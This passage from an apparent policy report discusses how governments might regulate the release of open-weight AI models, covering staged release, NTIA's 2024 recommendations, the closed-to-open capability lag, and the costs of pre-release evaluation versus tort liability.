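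Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model in stages as they produce credible evidence that they can manage its risks, with more restricted access when the danger is greater. They point out that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A common rule would prevent this among the companies it covered, and would also help careful developers that worry about losing customers to reckless ones.

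In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out. It recommended collecting evidence, deciding in advance what would justify action, and measuring how long open models take to match closed ones. It conceded that evidence of a danger might appear only after a model that posed it existed.

The gap between closed and open models could give the government some warning. If a closed model shows a new ability to attack computer networks, officials can expect open models to match it later. The average lag has recently been a few months. That is too little time to pass a new law, but it could be enough to apply an existing one.

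Rules that apply before release impose costs even when the model would have caused no harm. An independent evaluation costing $2 million would be minor for a company that had spent $150 million on training, but could stop a university from publishing a model that cost $500,000. If the rule discouraged too many releases, researchers would have fewer models to study and businesses would depend more on a few large companies. Officials could exempt models with limited abilities, though they would need a cheap way to identify them. Regulators might also come to favour the companies they oversee, which is one reason van der Merwe and colleagues would keep tort law. If a developer skipped a required test and someone was hurt, a court could treat the violation as strong evidence of negligence.
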